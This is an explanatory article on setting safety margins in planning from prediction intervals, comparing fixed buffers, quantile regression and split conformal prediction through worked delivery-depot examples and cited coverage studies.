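# Using conformal and quantile prediction intervals to set safety margins in planning systems

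## Fixed buffers and margins based on predictions

A safety margin is the amount a planner adds to a prediction so that the plan can absorb an unfavourable outcome. Airlines carry contingency fuel beyond what they expect to burn, grid operators hold generating capacity in reserve, and a hospital that expects an operation to last two hours may keep the theatre free for two and a half. Many margins are fixed buffers, set by a rule that takes little or no account of the case at hand, such as adding a set number of minutes or a set percentage. Fixed buffers are easy to apply and to check afterwards.

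The alternative to a fixed buffer is to calculate the margin from the errors of past predictions, using quantile regression or conformal prediction. Quantile regression trains a model to predict a high value that the outcome will seldom exceed. Conformal prediction measures a model's errors on past cases and uses them to set a range around each new prediction.

### What a regressor supplies

A regressor is a model that predicts a number, such as a duration, fuel burn or load, from information the planner has beforehand. Uber's *DeepETA* describes the regressor the company uses to predict arrival times. A routing engine adds up the expected times for each stretch of road. A neural network then uses the origin, destination, time of day, traffic and type of request to predict how far that sum will be from the actual trip time. Uber uses the corrected estimate to calculate fares, match riders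 to drivers and plan deliveries.

A forecast is usually a point prediction, a single number near the middle of what might happen, so a plan that allows exactly that much will fail about half the time. In *Choice under uncertainty*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook, a baker who expects to sell 500 bagels and bakes 500 has only a 50% chance of meeting the day's demand. The chapter distinguishes this forecast from the decision of how many bagels to bake, which also depends on the costs of running out and of having some left over.

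Durations also tend to exceed the typical value by more than they fall short of it, since a vehicle can arrive very late but only a little early. Abid, Holmgren and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Emergency Medical Dispatch*, examined two years of ambulance trips in the Skåne region of Sweden. Half the trips took no more than 31 minutes, but 5% took over 70 and 1% over 94. The spread was narrower among trips on the same route at the same hour of day, but the standard deviation was still typically about 7 minutes.

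Relying on point predictions can lead a planner to choose the wrong option. Abid and colleagues imagine a dispatcher with two ambulances, one due in 10 minutes give or take 5, the other in 11 minutes give or take 1. The first has the earlier predicted arrival, but the second is the safer choice if the patient needs help within 12 minutes. According to *Conformal Predictive Distributions for Contextual Order Fulfillment Optimization* (Ye, Hijazi and Van Hentenryck, 2026), retailers have the same difficulty when choosing a warehouse and a carrier, because a single estimated delivery date doesn't show how likely a delivery is to be late or how late it could be.

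### A delivery run with a 15-minute buffer

A depot might use a regressor to predict how long each delivery run will take, then add a flat 15 minutes to every prediction. If the regressor predicts 40 minutes, the depot books the van's next run for 55 minutes after departure. If the van returns in 38 minutes, it stands idle for 17. If it takes 60, the next run starts 5 minutes late and may delay the one after it. *A Robust Chance Constrained Approach to Surgery Scheduling* (Caserta, García Romero and Vaquero, 2026) describes the same problem in operating theatres, where fixed buffering rules can look efficient on paper but let early overruns build up through the day.

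They also write down what the buffer should achieve. The planned duration *p* is the expected duration *μ* plus a buffer *b*(*α*), and the buffer must be large enough that

Pr(actual duration > *p*) ≤ *α*,

where *α* is the chance of an overrun that the planner will accept. The depot's 15 minutes has no *α* attached. To find out what risk it leaves, the depot has to look at its records.

Suppose it has records of 100 earlier runs, 80 on dry days and 20 in heavy rain, each with a predicted time of 40 minutes. The figures are made up.

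| Time beyond the 40-minute prediction | Dry days | Heavy rain | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes or less, early returns included | 72 | 4 | 76 |
| over 5, up to 10 minutes | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| over 10, up to 15 minutes | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| over 15, up to 20 minutes | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| over 20, up to 25 minutes | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| over 25, up to 30 minutes | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The flat 15-minute buffer was enough for 92 of the 100 runs. The van overran its slot on the other eight, all of which were among the 20 runs made in rain. On 72 of the 80 dry runs, at least 10 of the 15 minutes went unused. The overall rate of 92% therefore doesn't show that the buffer was often too small in the rain and much larger than needed on most dry runs.

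### Three ways to size the margin

The flat rule is the simplest. Someone chose a 15-minute buffer, perhaps from experience or after a bad week, and it stays the same until someone changes it, even if the regressor improves or the roads get worse.

A depot with records can instead use a percentile of all its past errors. It sorts the 100 overruns from smallest to largest and takes the 90th. If that overrun is 12 minutes, a 12-minute margin would have covered 90 of the 100 runs. The margin now has a stated risk, and the depot can recompute it at any time. *Travel Time Reliability*, a brochure from the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), gives drivers similar advice based on past travel times rather than a model's errors. In its example, a trip that takes 20 minutes on average needs 8 more for the driver to arrive on time 95% of the time.

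Every run still gets the same 12 minutes, which cover all 80 dry runs but only 10 of the 20 wet ones. Pooling the errors quantifies the overall risk but makes the imbalance between easy and hard days slightly worse.

The remaining option is to vary the margin by case. Of the 80 dry runs, 72 (90%) overran by 5 minutes or less, and of the 20 wet runs, 18 (90%) overran by 25 minutes or less. If the depot uses those limits as margins, it books 45 minutes on a dry day and 65 in heavy rain.

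| | Flat rule | Percentile of all errors | Margin by case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin, dry / rain | 15 / 15 min | 12 / 12 min | 5 / 25 min |
| Dry runs within plan | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Wet runs within plan | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| All runs within plan | 92 | 90 | 90 |
| Margin booked over 100 runs | 1,500 min | 1,200 min | 900 min |
| Longest overrun past the plan | up to 15 min | up to 18 min | up to 5 min |

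The margin by case has the same overall record as the pooled percentile, but it books a quarter less time and never leaves the next run more than 5 minutes late. It has two more late runs than the flat buffer, however, and eight of its ten late runs fall on dry days, when the flat buffer had none. A manager who counts late runs and ignores how late they were could reasonably prefer the flat buffer.

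To set the margin by case, the depot must also know before the van leaves that heavy rain is coming. The 25-minute margin is based on only 20 wet runs, so one more bad storm in the records could change it by several minutes. Real cases differ in route, hour, load and driver as well as weather, and no depot has enough history to keep a separate list of errors for every combination. The margin therefore has to come from a model that learns how the spread of outcomes varies with the case.

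Studies commonly find that the spread of prediction errors varies. Uber reports that the distribution of its errors differs a lot between deliveries and rides, between long and short trips, and between regions of the world. *Data-Driven Stochastic VRP* (2026), a study of routing for utility repair crews, found that the spread of errors in predicted job times varied by job type and date, and concluded that a single constant variance was inadequate.

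### Quantiles, intervals and coverage

A quantile is the value that an outcome stays at or below with a stated probability. A percentile is a quantile with that probability given in hundredths, so the 90% quantile is the 90th percentile. A quantile depends on the group of cases it describes. In the depot's records, the 90% quantile of run duration is 65 minutes for wet runs but 52 minutes for all 100 runs together.

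A prediction interval is a range that should contain one future outcome with a stated probability. It is easily confused with a confidence interval, which usually concerns a fixed but unknown quantity such as a mean (Chatfield, 1998, *Prediction Intervals*). If run times have a standard deviation of 8 minutes, 100 runs give a 95% confidence interval for the mean of about ±1.6 minutes, and 10,000 runs narrow it to about ±0.16 minutes. Individual run times still vary as much as before, so a planner who used the confidence interval as a safety margin would have almost no margin for that variation.

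The two ends of a prediction interval are quantiles. *Choice under uncertainty* points out that a 10% quantile and a 90% quantile together make an 80% interval. Many planners need only the upper end, because a van that arrives early causes few problems compared with one that arrives late. This one-sided interval is an upper bound, and the safety margin is the distance from the point prediction up to that bound. The top of an 80% interval with equal tails is a 90% upper bound, not an 80% one, because half of the 20% that falls outside the interval lies below it.

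Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their intervals. The miss rate, written *α*, is the share that may fall outside, so a target coverage of 90% means *α* = 0.1. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, state the usual aim as

Pr(*Y* ∈ *C*(*X*)) ≥ 1 − *α*,

where *X* stands for the facts about the new case, *C*(*X*) for the interval that the method builds from them, and *Y* for the outcome. This is marginal coverage: the probability is an average over all cases, easy and hard together. The pooled 12-minute margin meets a 90% target in this sense while failing half the wet runs. Coverage within one kind of case, such as wet days, is conditional coverage.

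The miss rate also applies to one run at a time. If ten vans go out, each with an independent 10% chance of overrunning, the chance that at least one overruns is about 65%.

### Where the errors come from

One weakness of the depot's table is that it tests each margin on the same runs used to set it. Regressors have a related problem, because they usually fit their training cases better than they predict new ones. Chatfield gives this as a main reason why prediction intervals tend to be too narrow, along with uncertainty about the choice of model and changes in the world. To correct for the closer fit to training cases, the modeller can use a calibration set, which consists of past cases kept out of training and used only to measure errors. An interval is well calibrated if its coverage on new cases matches its target.

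Past prediction errors are useful only if the future resembles the past. The standard assumption is exchangeability, which means that the joint distribution stays the same under any reordering of the data. *An Introduction to Conformal Inference for Economists* (Paul and Schaffer, 2024) gives this definition. For three outcomes, Pr(*Y*₁, *Y*₂, *Y*₃) = Pr(*Y*₂, *Y*₁, *Y*₃), and likewise for every other order. If tomorrow's run were shuffled into the depot's log of past runs, no one could tell from the errors which run was new. Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than the common one that cases are independent and identically distributed. Cards dealt without replacement are exchangeable but not independent, because the last card is certain once the others are known. Conformal prediction needs exchangeability for its guarantee of marginal coverage. Records in time order often violate it, because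 traffic grows, seasons change and drivers learn the route.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or calibrate a model and the data it receives in use. Even a change in the weather can cause it. If half of next month's runs are in heavy rain instead of a fifth, the pooled 12-minute margin covers all the dry runs and half the wet ones, so coverage drops from 90% to 75%. The margin by case still covers 90%, because it already allows for rain.

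Now suppose that roadworks add 10 minutes to every run, but the regressor, trained on older data, still predicts 40. On wet days the 25-minute margin covers 12 runs in 20 instead of 18. On dry days the 5-minute margin is enough only for runs that would have come back at least 5 minutes early before the roadworks. The flat 15-minute margin still covers 72 of the 80 dry runs. It does badly in the rain, as it did before, but part of the idle time it creates on dry days protects against a change that nobody had measured. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) shows that such changes can also reduce the coverage of calculated intervals. On one real data set, coverage stayed far below its 90% target for a long stretch.

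A planner who replaces a fixed 15-minute buffer with a calculated 5-minute one gives up some protection that the error records didn't capture. Under what conditions can a calibrated interval safely replace the fixed buffer?

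## Predicting a quantile directly

The depot could find its 90% limits by sorting past runs because it had divided them only by rain. When more inputs matter, quantile regression replaces the sorting with a single minimisation over all past cases, so it can use similar runs to set a limit for a run with no exact precedent.

Bassett and Koenker introduced the method in *Regression Quantiles* (1978). Fitting a line to the median is much older. In *Quantile regression 40 years on* (2017), Koenker traces it to Boscovich and Laplace, who minimised the sum of absolute errors, and to Edgeworth, who removed a constraint from their method in 1888. As far as Koenker knew, nobody before the mid-1970s had thought it worth modelling any quantile except the median.

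### The pinball loss

Ordinary regression minimises squared errors and so predicts a mean. Quantile regression minimises the pinball loss, which gives different weights to predictions that are too low and too high. For a quantile level *τ*, a prediction *q* and an outcome *y*,

loss = *τ*(*y* − *q*) if *y* > *q*, and (1 − *τ*)(*q* − *y*) if *y* ≤ *q*.

An upper bound with miss rate *α* uses *τ* = 1 − *α*. At *τ* = 0.95, a minute of underestimation adds 19 times as much to the pinball loss as a minute of overestimation. At *τ* = 0.5 the two add the same amount, and the best prediction is the median.

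To see why the minimum falls at the chosen quantile, raise the prediction *q* by one small unit. Let *F*(*q*) be the probability that the outcome is at or below *q*. With probability 1 − *F*(*q*) the outcome lies above the prediction, and the loss drops by *τ*. With probability *F*(*q*) it lies below, and the loss rises by 1 − *τ*. The expected change is

(1 − *τ*)*F*(*q*) − *τ*(1 − *F*(*q*)) = *F*(*q*) − *τ*.

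Raising the prediction *q* lowers the expected loss while *F*(*q*) is less than *τ* and increases it once *F*(*q*) exceeds *τ*. The expected loss is therefore lowest where *F*(*q*) = *τ*, which is the definition of the *τ* quantile.

Suppose five delivery runs took 34, 37, 40, 46 and 63 minutes, and the depot's planner wants to predict the 75% quantile. Each run adds 0.75 to the loss for every minute it takes beyond the prediction, or 0.25 for every minute it takes less than the prediction.

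| Prediction | Loss from longer runs | Loss from shorter runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 min | 21.75 | 2.25 | 24.00 |
| 44 min (the mean) | 15.75 | 5.25 | 21.00 |
| 46 min | 12.75 | 6.75 | 19.50 |
| 50 min | 9.75 | 10.75 | 20.50 |
| 63 min | 0 | 23.75 | 23.75 |

The best prediction is 46 minutes, the shortest of the five times that at least 75% of the runs did not exceed. If the longest run had taken 90 minutes, the mean would have risen from 44 to 49.4, but the 75% quantile would still be 46. The best prediction is 63 minutes at *τ* = 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, because five runs are too few to distinguish those levels.

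### Models that predict quantiles

Linear quantile regression predicts *q*(*x*) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*ₙ*x*ₙ and chooses the coefficients that minimise the total pinball loss on the training cases. Each quantile level gets its own coefficients, so rain can add 3 minutes to the median and 20 to the 90% quantile. If rain is the only input, the problem splits into one for dry runs and one for wet runs, as Koenker shows for any yes-or-no input, and the solution is the ordinary quantile of each group. The depot would again get limits of 45 minutes for dry runs and 65 for wet ones. With more inputs, runs of different kinds share coefficients, so the model can predict for combinations absent from the training cases.

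Quantile regression forests, which Meinshausen (2006) proposed in a paper of that name, don't minimise the pinball loss at all. They adapt the random forest, a collection of decision trees that each sort cases into groups, or leaves, by a series of splits on the inputs. The method has four steps:

1. Grow many trees, each on a random resample of the training cases, with only a random subset of the inputs available at each split.
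2. Keep every outcome in each leaf. An ordinary forest keeps only the mean.
3. Send the new case down every tree. In each tree, the training cases in the same leaf share a weight of 1 equally, and all others get zero. Average these weights over the trees.
4. Put the training outcomes in order and add up their weights, starting from the smallest. The *τ* quantile is the outcome at which the sum reaches *τ*.

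For a wet run at five o'clock, the forest in effect makes a weighted list of similar past runs and takes the limit from that list. It cannot predict a time longer than the longest one in its training data. The trees also split the data to separate average outcomes. If rain widened the spread of run times without changing the average, the forest would rarely split on rain and would mix wet runs with dry ones.

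Meinshausen proved that the forest's estimates approach the true quantiles as data accumulate, under conditions that include each leaf holding a growing number of cases but a shrinking share of the total. On five small data sets, none of five rival methods did significantly better than the forest. Its 95% intervals missed 10 of 506 cases in data on Boston house prices, fewer than the expected 25. In fuel data for the 50 American states and the District of Columbia, they missed about 10%, twice the intended 5%.

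Gradient boosting adds small trees one after another, each correcting the sum of those before it. For the pinball loss, the correction signal is *τ* for a training case above the current prediction and −(1 − *τ*) for a case below it. The average signal over a group of cases equals *τ* minus the group's current coverage. Each new tree therefore isolates groups with the wrong coverage and adjusts their predictions slightly. XGBoost, a popular boosting program, adds one tree per quantile level in every round, so the computation needed for training grows roughly in proportion to the number of levels, according to *TabPFN-3* (2026).

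A neural network can predict several quantiles at once. Its earlier layers compute a shared representation of the input, and the final layer turns that into one output per quantile level. Training minimises the pinball loss summed over all the outputs. Many pretrained forecasting models work this way, including Chronos-2, TiRex and TimesFM (*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models*, 2026). Their developers train them on large collections of time series, and users apply them to new series without retraining.

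TabPFN is a pretrained neural network for tabular data. It takes the past cases and the new case together as input and returns a probability for each of many narrow ranges of the outcome. The user can compute any quantile from these probabilities. In its developers' benchmark, *TabPFN-3* had a lower pinball loss than linear quantile regression, XGBoost and quantile forests at quantile levels from 10% to 90%.

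A low pinball loss doesn't guarantee the right coverage, because the loss also rewards accurate predictions and narrow intervals. *Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from blood glucose data. ARIMA, a classical forecasting model, looked the best calibrated on a score based on the pinball loss, but not in a direct comparison of stated and observed frequencies.

### Quantile crossing

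Quantile models fitted separately at each level can give inconsistent predictions. Suppose the depot's fitted median run time is 20 minutes plus 3 per stop, and its fitted 90% quantile is 16 minutes plus 5 per stop. These give 50 and 66 minutes for ten stops, but 23 and 21 minutes for one stop, where the upper bound is below the median. Any two lines with different slopes cross, although the crossing may lie outside the range of the data. For this reason, Koenker regards linear quantile models for time series as local approximations at best.

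The simplest repair, called monotone rearrangement, is to sort the predicted values for each case so that the lowest goes to the lowest level. If levels *τ*₁ < *τ*₂ have predictions *q*₁ > *q*₂, swapping them lowers the combined pinball loss by (*τ*₂ − *τ*₁)(*q*₁ − *q*₂), whatever the outcome. In the one-stop example that is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. Sorting restores the order but doesn't correct the coverage. The repaired 90% bound is still only 2 minutes above the median, which suggests that the model had few short runs to learn from.

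Other methods prevent crossing by design. A network can output the lowest quantile and then add non-negative steps to get the higher ones. A quantile forest computes every quantile from one weighted distribution, so a higher level never gets a lower value.

### Why a 95% quantile often covers less than 95%

Linear quantile regression has almost exactly the right coverage on its training data by construction. Koenker explains that if *N* of the *n* training cases lie strictly below the fitted quantile and the model has *p* coefficients, *τ* must lie between *N*/*n* and (*N* + *p*)/*n*. With 500 runs and 10 coefficients, a fit at *τ* = 0.95 leaves between 465 and 475 runs strictly below it even if the inputs are pure noise, so training coverage can't show whether the model is any good.

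New cases don't share this property, because the coefficients have partly fitted the noise in the old ones. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation*, calculated the effect for data that truly follow a linear model with normally distributed inputs. With *d* inputs and *n* training cases, and *d*/*n* small, coverage at a level above one half is about

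*τ* − (*τ* − ½)·*d*/*n*.

With ten cases per input, a 90% quantile covers about 86% of new cases. The same formula gives 90.5% coverage for a 95% quantile, so the quantile misses 9.5% of new cases instead of 5%.

The shortfall occurs even when the coefficient errors are as likely to raise a prediction as to lower it. Outcomes usually become rarer further into the tail, so a bound that is 5 minutes too low loses more cases than a bound 5 minutes too high gains, and average coverage falls below the target.

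Flexible models can do much worse. Bai and colleagues trained linear models and neural networks to predict a 90% quantile on six real data sets and measured coverage on a fifth of the cases, which they had held back. Results for four of them were:

| Data | Training cases | Inputs | Linear | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community crime | 1,599 | 100 | 89% | 76% | 63% |
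| School achievement | 1,728 | 39 | 89% | 83% | 70% |
| Medical spending | 12,628 | 139 | 90% | 85% | 79% |
| Bicycle hire | 8,708 | 18 | 90% | 89% | 88% |

The large network had 512 units in each hidden layer and the small one 64. In theory, coverage can fall further. A linear model with many more inputs than training cases can pass through every training point, and Bai and colleagues show that its coverage of new cases is then close to 50%, whatever level the modeller chose.

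Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2025), in *Correcting the Coverage Bias of Quantile Regression*, found a similar pattern in simulations with 300 training cases and a 90% coverage target. Coverage was on target with one input and visibly off with 15 or 30. With 90 inputs, the miss rate was more than twice the intended 10%.

They then corrected the bias by refitting at a higher nominal level, which they chose by estimating coverage with each case left out of the training data in turn. This worked when there were at least ten cases per input. With fewer, even a level close to 100% left too many misses, so they also had to penalise large coefficients. Conformalized quantile regression (CQR) instead adds a constant, calculated from held-out cases, to every prediction.

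Misspecification, a wrong assumption about the form of the relationship, is a separate problem that more data won't fix. If the true 95% limit climbs steeply once a van is nearly full, a straight line will be too high for some loads and too low for others, yet 95% of all outcomes can still fall below it. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* found such offsetting errors in a model that predicted traffic speeds in Seattle. When the model forecast congestion, 29% of the speeds exceeded its 90% quantile, but opposite errors at other times hid this in the overall figure.

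The third difficulty is that few observations lie in the tail. Of 500 cases, only about 12 fall beyond the 97.5th percentile. That count has a standard deviation of about 3.5, so another sample of 500 could easily have 6 or 19. In large samples the standard error of an estimated quantile is approximately

√(*τ*(1 − *τ*)/*n*) / *f*(*q*),

where *f*(*q*) is the density of outcomes at the quantile. For normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 8 minutes, 500 cases give a standard error of about 1 minute at the 97.5% quantile, compared with less than half a minute at the median. A long tail of delays makes *f*(*q*) smaller and the estimate worse.

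Dividing the data makes the shortage worse. If a fifth of the 500 runs were wet, only two or three of them would lie beyond the 97.5% limit for wet runs. A sample of 500 is more likely than not to contain no case beyond the true 99.9% quantile. A model can still estimate that quantile, but the estimate comes almost entirely from the model's assumptions.

### Normal-theory, bootstrap and Bayesian intervals

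The traditional interval explicitly assumes that errors are normally distributed with the right mean and, in its simplest form, the same spread in every case. Its upper bound is the predicted mean plus a multiple of the estimated standard deviation of the errors, 1.645 for a 95% bound. Under this assumption, every case helps to estimate the tail, which reduces the standard error at the 97.5% quantile in the example above from 1 minute to about 0.6. Travel times seldom fit the assumption. For the Skåne ambulance trips, a normal curve through the median of 31 minutes and the 95% quantile of 70 puts the slowest 1% beyond 86 minutes, but the actual figure was 94. The curve also implies that 5% of trips took less than minus 8 minutes. Adler and colleagues fitted different output layers to pretrained forecasting models and found that normal distributions gave intervals that were consistently too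 wide. Quantile outputs and more flexible distributions did about equally well, so the problem was the normal distribution rather than assuming a distribution at all.

The bootstrap randomly samples the training data with replacement, refits the model to the sample and repeats this many times. The spread of the refitted predictions measures uncertainty about the fitted model. For a prediction interval, the modeller must also add the variation of individual outcomes, usually by drawing from past errors. The basic version assumes that cases are independent and that errors are equally likely in every kind of case. The second assumption is false if wet runs vary more than dry ones. Errors taken from the training data are also too small if the model has overfitted. *Can Tabular Foundation Models Amortize Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that resampling doesn't automatically remain valid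 with pretrained models for tables, but its tests concern intervals for the underlying regression function rather than for new outcomes.

A Bayesian model starts with prior probabilities for its parameters, updates them with the data and averages its predictions over the updated probabilities. The interval includes uncertainty about the parameters as well as ordinary variation in outcomes, which helps when data are few. Coverage is right on average if the prior and the assumed distribution of outcomes are both correct, but it may not be if either is wrong. Bai and colleagues note that Bayesian neural networks and averages of several networks typically come without a coverage guarantee. TabPFN, which is trained on simulated data sets, also approximates a Bayesian prediction, with the choice of simulations serving as the prior.

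### Coverage in comparisons from 2025 and 2026

In *TabReliBench*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared these approaches on 81 regression data sets. They drew up to 10,000 cases from each and used five random splits, training on half the cases and testing on the rest. At a 90% target, seven pretrained models for tables generally came close to the right coverage with narrow intervals. XGBoost covered far too few cases even though its intervals were the widest. BART, a Bayesian method that adds up many small trees, covered too many, with intervals much wider than those of the pretrained models. Predictive accuracy was a poor guide to coverage. Coverage errors were most strongly associated with the number of training cases, both in total and per input, which fits the theory of overfitting.

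TabPFN's coverage varied more in other tests. In *TabPFN* (2025), its 95% intervals averaged 95.2% coverage over five real data sets, with some variation between them. In *Conformal Prediction and Conditional Coverage for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), its uncorrected intervals had coverage between 88% and 94.5% on nine test problems, and conformal corrections brought coverage to about 95%.

All of these tests used tabular data. Tree-based models did far worse on energy time series. In *FETS Benchmark* (2026), the median coverage shortfall for 80% intervals was 49 percentage points with XGBoost and 79 with random forests, which means about 31% coverage for XGBoost and almost none for random forests. The study attributes this to calibration rather than a limit of the models, and it repeated the training with CQR.

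Pretrained forecasting models start out better calibrated. Adler and colleagues tested five of them on six data sets, including shopping, crime and heart-rate records, and compared the share of outcomes below each predicted quantile with the quantile's stated level. The average gap was mostly near or below 5 percentage points, except on patent data, where every model did badly. ARIMA and N-BEATS, a neural network trained separately on each data set, had larger gaps and usually gave intervals that were too wide. The pretrained models became overconfident in long forecasts when they had to use their own predictions as input.

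*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* is broader, with 14 models and 55 data set configurations, and its results are less favourable. The average gap was about 5 points for the best models, similar to what Adler and colleagues found, but 15 points for Sundial, whose 80% intervals covered only 40% of outcomes. Measuring each forecast step separately raised the gap by 40% on average, because errors at different steps had partly cancelled out.

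Combining quantiles can also hide or create errors. *t₀* (2026) evaluates a forecasting model on 97 tasks and reports coverage within 1.4 percentage points of the stated level at each of eleven quantiles, but both intervals built from those quantiles had slightly too little coverage.

A 5-point gap matters for safety margins because at the 95% level it would double the misses, from 5% to 10%. Both of the larger forecasting studies also base their main results on levels from 10% to 90%, where there are far more data than in the tail.

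Even a leading model's intervals can have coverage far from the intended level on a particular data set. On daily traffic data from Seattle, Chronos-2's 90% intervals covered 77% of outcomes. After the researchers used the earliest forecasts to adjust the model's quantile levels, its intervals covered 91% of later outcomes.

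## Calibrating an interval with held-out errors

Conformal prediction uses past errors to correct later intervals, much as the researchers did with Chronos-2, but it follows a fixed procedure that comes with a proof. It works with any regressor, even an inaccurate one. The planner measures the regressor's errors on cases kept out of training, picks one of the larger errors by its rank, and adds it to each new prediction.

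Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik published an early version of conformal prediction in 1998. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, traces the method through two papers of 1999 and a book of 2005, which he and Gammerman wrote with colleagues. The original method is slow because it refits the model for every possible outcome of the new case. In 2002 Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced a version that fits the model only once. They called it inductive conformal prediction, but it is now more often called split conformal prediction.

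### Split conformal prediction

To calculate an upper bound with miss rate *α*, the planner takes five steps:

1. Split the past cases at random into a training set and a calibration set of *n* cases.
2. Fit the regressor to the training set only.
3. Score each calibration case. The conformity score is the overrun, *s* = *Y* − *μ̂*(*X*), where *μ̂*(*X*) is the prediction and *Y* the outcome. It is negative if the outcome was below the prediction.
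4. Rank the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position *k* = (1 − *α*)(*n* + 1), rounded up to a whole number.
5. Add that score, *Q*, to the prediction for every new case.

For a two-sided interval, the score is the absolute error, |*Y* − *μ̂*(*X*)|, and the interval runs from *μ̂*(*x*) − *Q* to *μ̂*(*x*) + *Q*.

Suppose the depot keeps 19 delivery runs out of training, and their overruns in minutes, in order, are

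−9, −7, −6, −5, −4, −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 10, 13, 17, 26.

For a 90% upper bound, *k* = 0.9 × 20 = 18. The safety margin is the 18th smallest overrun, 17 minutes, so the depot books 57 minutes for a run predicted to take 40.

The rule uses *n* + 1 instead of *n* because the ranking must also include the new run. The difference is small but easy to get wrong in software. Many percentile functions interpolate between neighbouring values, and a common default would return 13.8 minutes for these 19 overruns, which is too small for the guarantee to hold. The depot's earlier margin, the 90th smallest of 100 overruns, was also too low, by one rank. The conformal rule takes the 91st, since 0.9 × 101 is 90.9, which rounds up to 91.

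### The rank argument

To prove this, we rank the new run's overrun, once it is known, with the other 19 from smallest to largest. The regressor trained on none of these 20 runs, so if the runs are exchangeable, their overruns are too. If there are no ties, the new overrun is therefore equally likely to be in any of the 20 positions. The run exceeds its booking only if its overrun is larger than at least 18 of the other 19, which puts it in position 19 or 20. The chance of that is 2 in 20, or 10%.

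In general, the new score is no larger than the *k*-th smallest calibration score exactly when it ranks *k*-th or lower among all *n* + 1 scores, which has probability *k*/(*n* + 1). Rounding up raises *k* by less than one, so

1 − *α* ≤ Pr(*Y* ≤ *μ̂*(*X*) + *Q*) ≤ 1 − *α* + 1/(*n* + 1).

*Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Romano, Patterson and Candès, 2019) proves both bounds for a more general choice of score. Ties between scores can only raise coverage, so the lower bound still holds, but the upper bound may not. In the paper's tests on counts of Facebook comments, tied scores gave some intervals more coverage than intended.

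With 19 runs, average coverage is exactly 90%, because 0.9 × 20 is a whole number. With 25 runs, the rank is 0.9 × 26 = 23.4, which rounds up to 24, so average coverage is 24/26, or 92.3%. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) gives a formula for the excess over the target, which is zero whenever (1 − *α*)(*n* + 1) is a whole number.

The guarantee does not depend on how accurate the regressor is or how its errors are distributed. A regressor that predicted 40 minutes for every run would get the same guarantee as an excellent one, but its larger errors would lead to a larger margin.

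The calibration runs must not influence the model, though. If the depot tries ten random splits and keeps the one with the smallest margin, it has selected for calibration errors that are small by chance, and the new run is no longer equally likely to take each rank.

### The smallest usable calibration set

The procedure needs a score in position *k*, so *k* cannot exceed *n*. That requires (1 − *α*)(*n* + 1) ≤ *n*, which rearranges to

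*n* ≥ 1/*α* − 1.

| Miss rate | Fewest calibration cases |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 1% | 99 |
| 0.1% | 999 |

With 98 cases and a 1% miss rate, for example, the rule requires the 99th smallest of 98 scores, which does not exist. *Predictive inference with the jackknife+* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) defines the bound as infinite in such cases, which is correct but does not give a planner a usable margin.

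A calibration set of the minimum size gives an unstable margin, because the margin is the largest overrun on record. If the depot wanted a 5% miss rate from its 19 runs, the margin would be 26 minutes, set entirely by one bad trip. If that van had broken down and returned two hours late, every run would get a two-hour margin until the depot recalibrated. A planner who wants a miss rate of 0.1% and a stable margin therefore needs several thousand calibration cases.

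### How coverage varies between calibration sets

The 90% guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new runs, but the depot has only one calibration set. If its 19 runs happened to be easy ones, the margin will stay too small until someone recalibrates it.

For independent cases without ties, the spread of coverage has an exact form. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that split conformal prediction depends only on the ranks of the scores, so one can replace each score by the share of all possible cases that score lower. These shares are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The coverage of the margin is the *k*-th smallest of *n* such numbers, and so it follows a Beta(*k*, *n* + 1 − *k*) distribution. Its mean is *k*/(*n* + 1), the figure from the rank argument. At a 10% miss rate the distribution gives:

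| Calibration cases | Distribution of coverage | Standard deviation | Middle 90% of calibration sets | Chance of coverage below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | Beta(18, 2) | 6.5 points | 77.4% to 98.1% | 20% |
| 99 | Beta(90, 10) | 3.0 points | 84.7% to 94.4% | 6% |
| 999 | Beta(900, 100) | 0.9 points | 88.4% to 91.5% | almost zero |

Using ten times as many cases cuts the spread to about a third. With 99 cases, one calibration set in twenty gives a margin that more than 15% of runs exceed, even though the method has worked as designed. The depot's observed coverage will vary more, with a standard deviation of about 4.2 points over the next 100 runs, because chance also affects the new runs.

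*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the usual guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, while the lower tail measures how often an unlucky calibration set occurs. A planner can control the tail as well by choosing a higher rank. Vovk shows that the chance of the true miss rate exceeding a limit *E* is

Pr(*B* ≤ *n* − *k*),

where *B* is the number of successes in *n* independent trials that each succeed with probability *E*. He notes that this also follows from the classical theory of tolerance regions, which are ranges calculated from a sample to contain a stated share of a population. With 99 cases and the 90th smallest score, the chance that more than 10% of future runs exceed the margin is about 46%. With the 95th smallest it falls to about 2.5%. With 999 cases the planner has to move only from the 900th score to about the 915th to be 95%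 confident.

This second guarantee suits safety margins better than the one that holds on average, because a planner rarely has a fresh calibration set for every decision. It requires some extra margin, especially when there are few records.

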